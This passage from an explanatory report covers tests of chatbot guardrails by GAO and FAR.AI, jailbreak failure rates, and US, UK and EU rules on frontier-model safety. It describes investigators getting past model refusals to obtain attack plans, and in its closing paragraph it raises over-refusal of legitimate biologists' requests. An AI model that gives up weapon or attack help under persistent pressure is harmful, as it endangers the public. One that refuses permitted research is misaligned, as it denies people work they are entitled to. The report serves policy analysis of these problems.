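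GAO checked the answers more thoroughly than most testers. Its staff did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, and judged each plan sufficient to carry out an attack, though they checked only the parts that experts thought they could check safely. This is much better evidence than an alarming screenshot, but it doesn't measure uplift, because GAO's summary doesn't compare the plans with any made without a chatbot. A person with a search engine and 12 hours might also have found a target and a method.

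Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood FAR.AI's. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, and its investigators could adapt to every refusal, but FAR.AI's software could not. The investigators also asked about bombs, drones and guns, which companies have generally guarded less closely than biology. GAO tested in the spring, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

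The result supports the claim that guardrails can't be complete, at least against people who persist. It is less clear how much guardrails slow those people down. Up to 12 hours is much longer than LBC's five minutes, but it includes the work of drawing up a plan, and GAO notes that the time depends on the subject and the user's experience. The investigators would have had to repeat the exercise on the same models without guardrails to find out how much of that time the guardrails added.

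Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving the safety of their platforms, which does not commit them to any specific change. Gleave had already called it nonsense to rely on voluntary promises and said that AI models were less regulated than restaurants.

### What the law requires

No federal law in the United States sets specific safety requirements for frontier models. California and New York have passed laws requiring their developers to publish safety reports, and an Illinois law will require outside auditors to evaluate their safety practices. Reporting requirements don't oblige developers to have effective guardrails. xAI published a detailed card for Grok 4.5, including the 0.73% figure, in the same week that FAR.AI was finding universal jailbreaks at $58 each.

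The federal government relies mostly on companies' cooperation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the programme, which already covered OpenAI and Anthropic, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Government testers had earlier helped OpenAI examine a flaw in ChatGPT agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. Such testing finds flaws before the public does, but companies can decline to take part.

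The order against Fable 5 showed that the government can also use compulsion, but that its tools are crude. Export controls can cut off foreigners' access to a model, or in practice everyone's, but they can't require a better classifier. The government used them on Fable 5, which later resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks.

The British government told LBC that developing chemical and biological weapons is illegal and that online platforms must act to prevent illegal content on their sites. The first rule applies to the person who asks for the instructions, and the second fits a network like X better than a private conversation with a chatbot. Neither rule sets a standard for how hard a guardrail should be to break.

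The European Union's written rules go further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce serious risks. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which take effect in December 2027, add requirements for robustness and cybersecurity. Conley and Chang point out that these rules don't specify whether testers should send single prompts or hold whole conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 18% with single prompts and 73% in whole conversations.

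FAR.AI has proposed a more exact rule, called a Minimal Standard. A model meets it if no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI lists can reliably get the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Governments could require this of models sold to the public sector. The standard is close to the rule Amer and colleagues asked for, which would specify both the adversary and how much failure is acceptable. Companies could train their models to resist the listed attacks and little else, so FAR.AI intends to keep revising the list. But a government that adopted the standard as it stands would reward companies for blocking attackers without checking whether they also block biologists. It would need to add a limit on wrongly refused requests, tested on the same model with the same settings.
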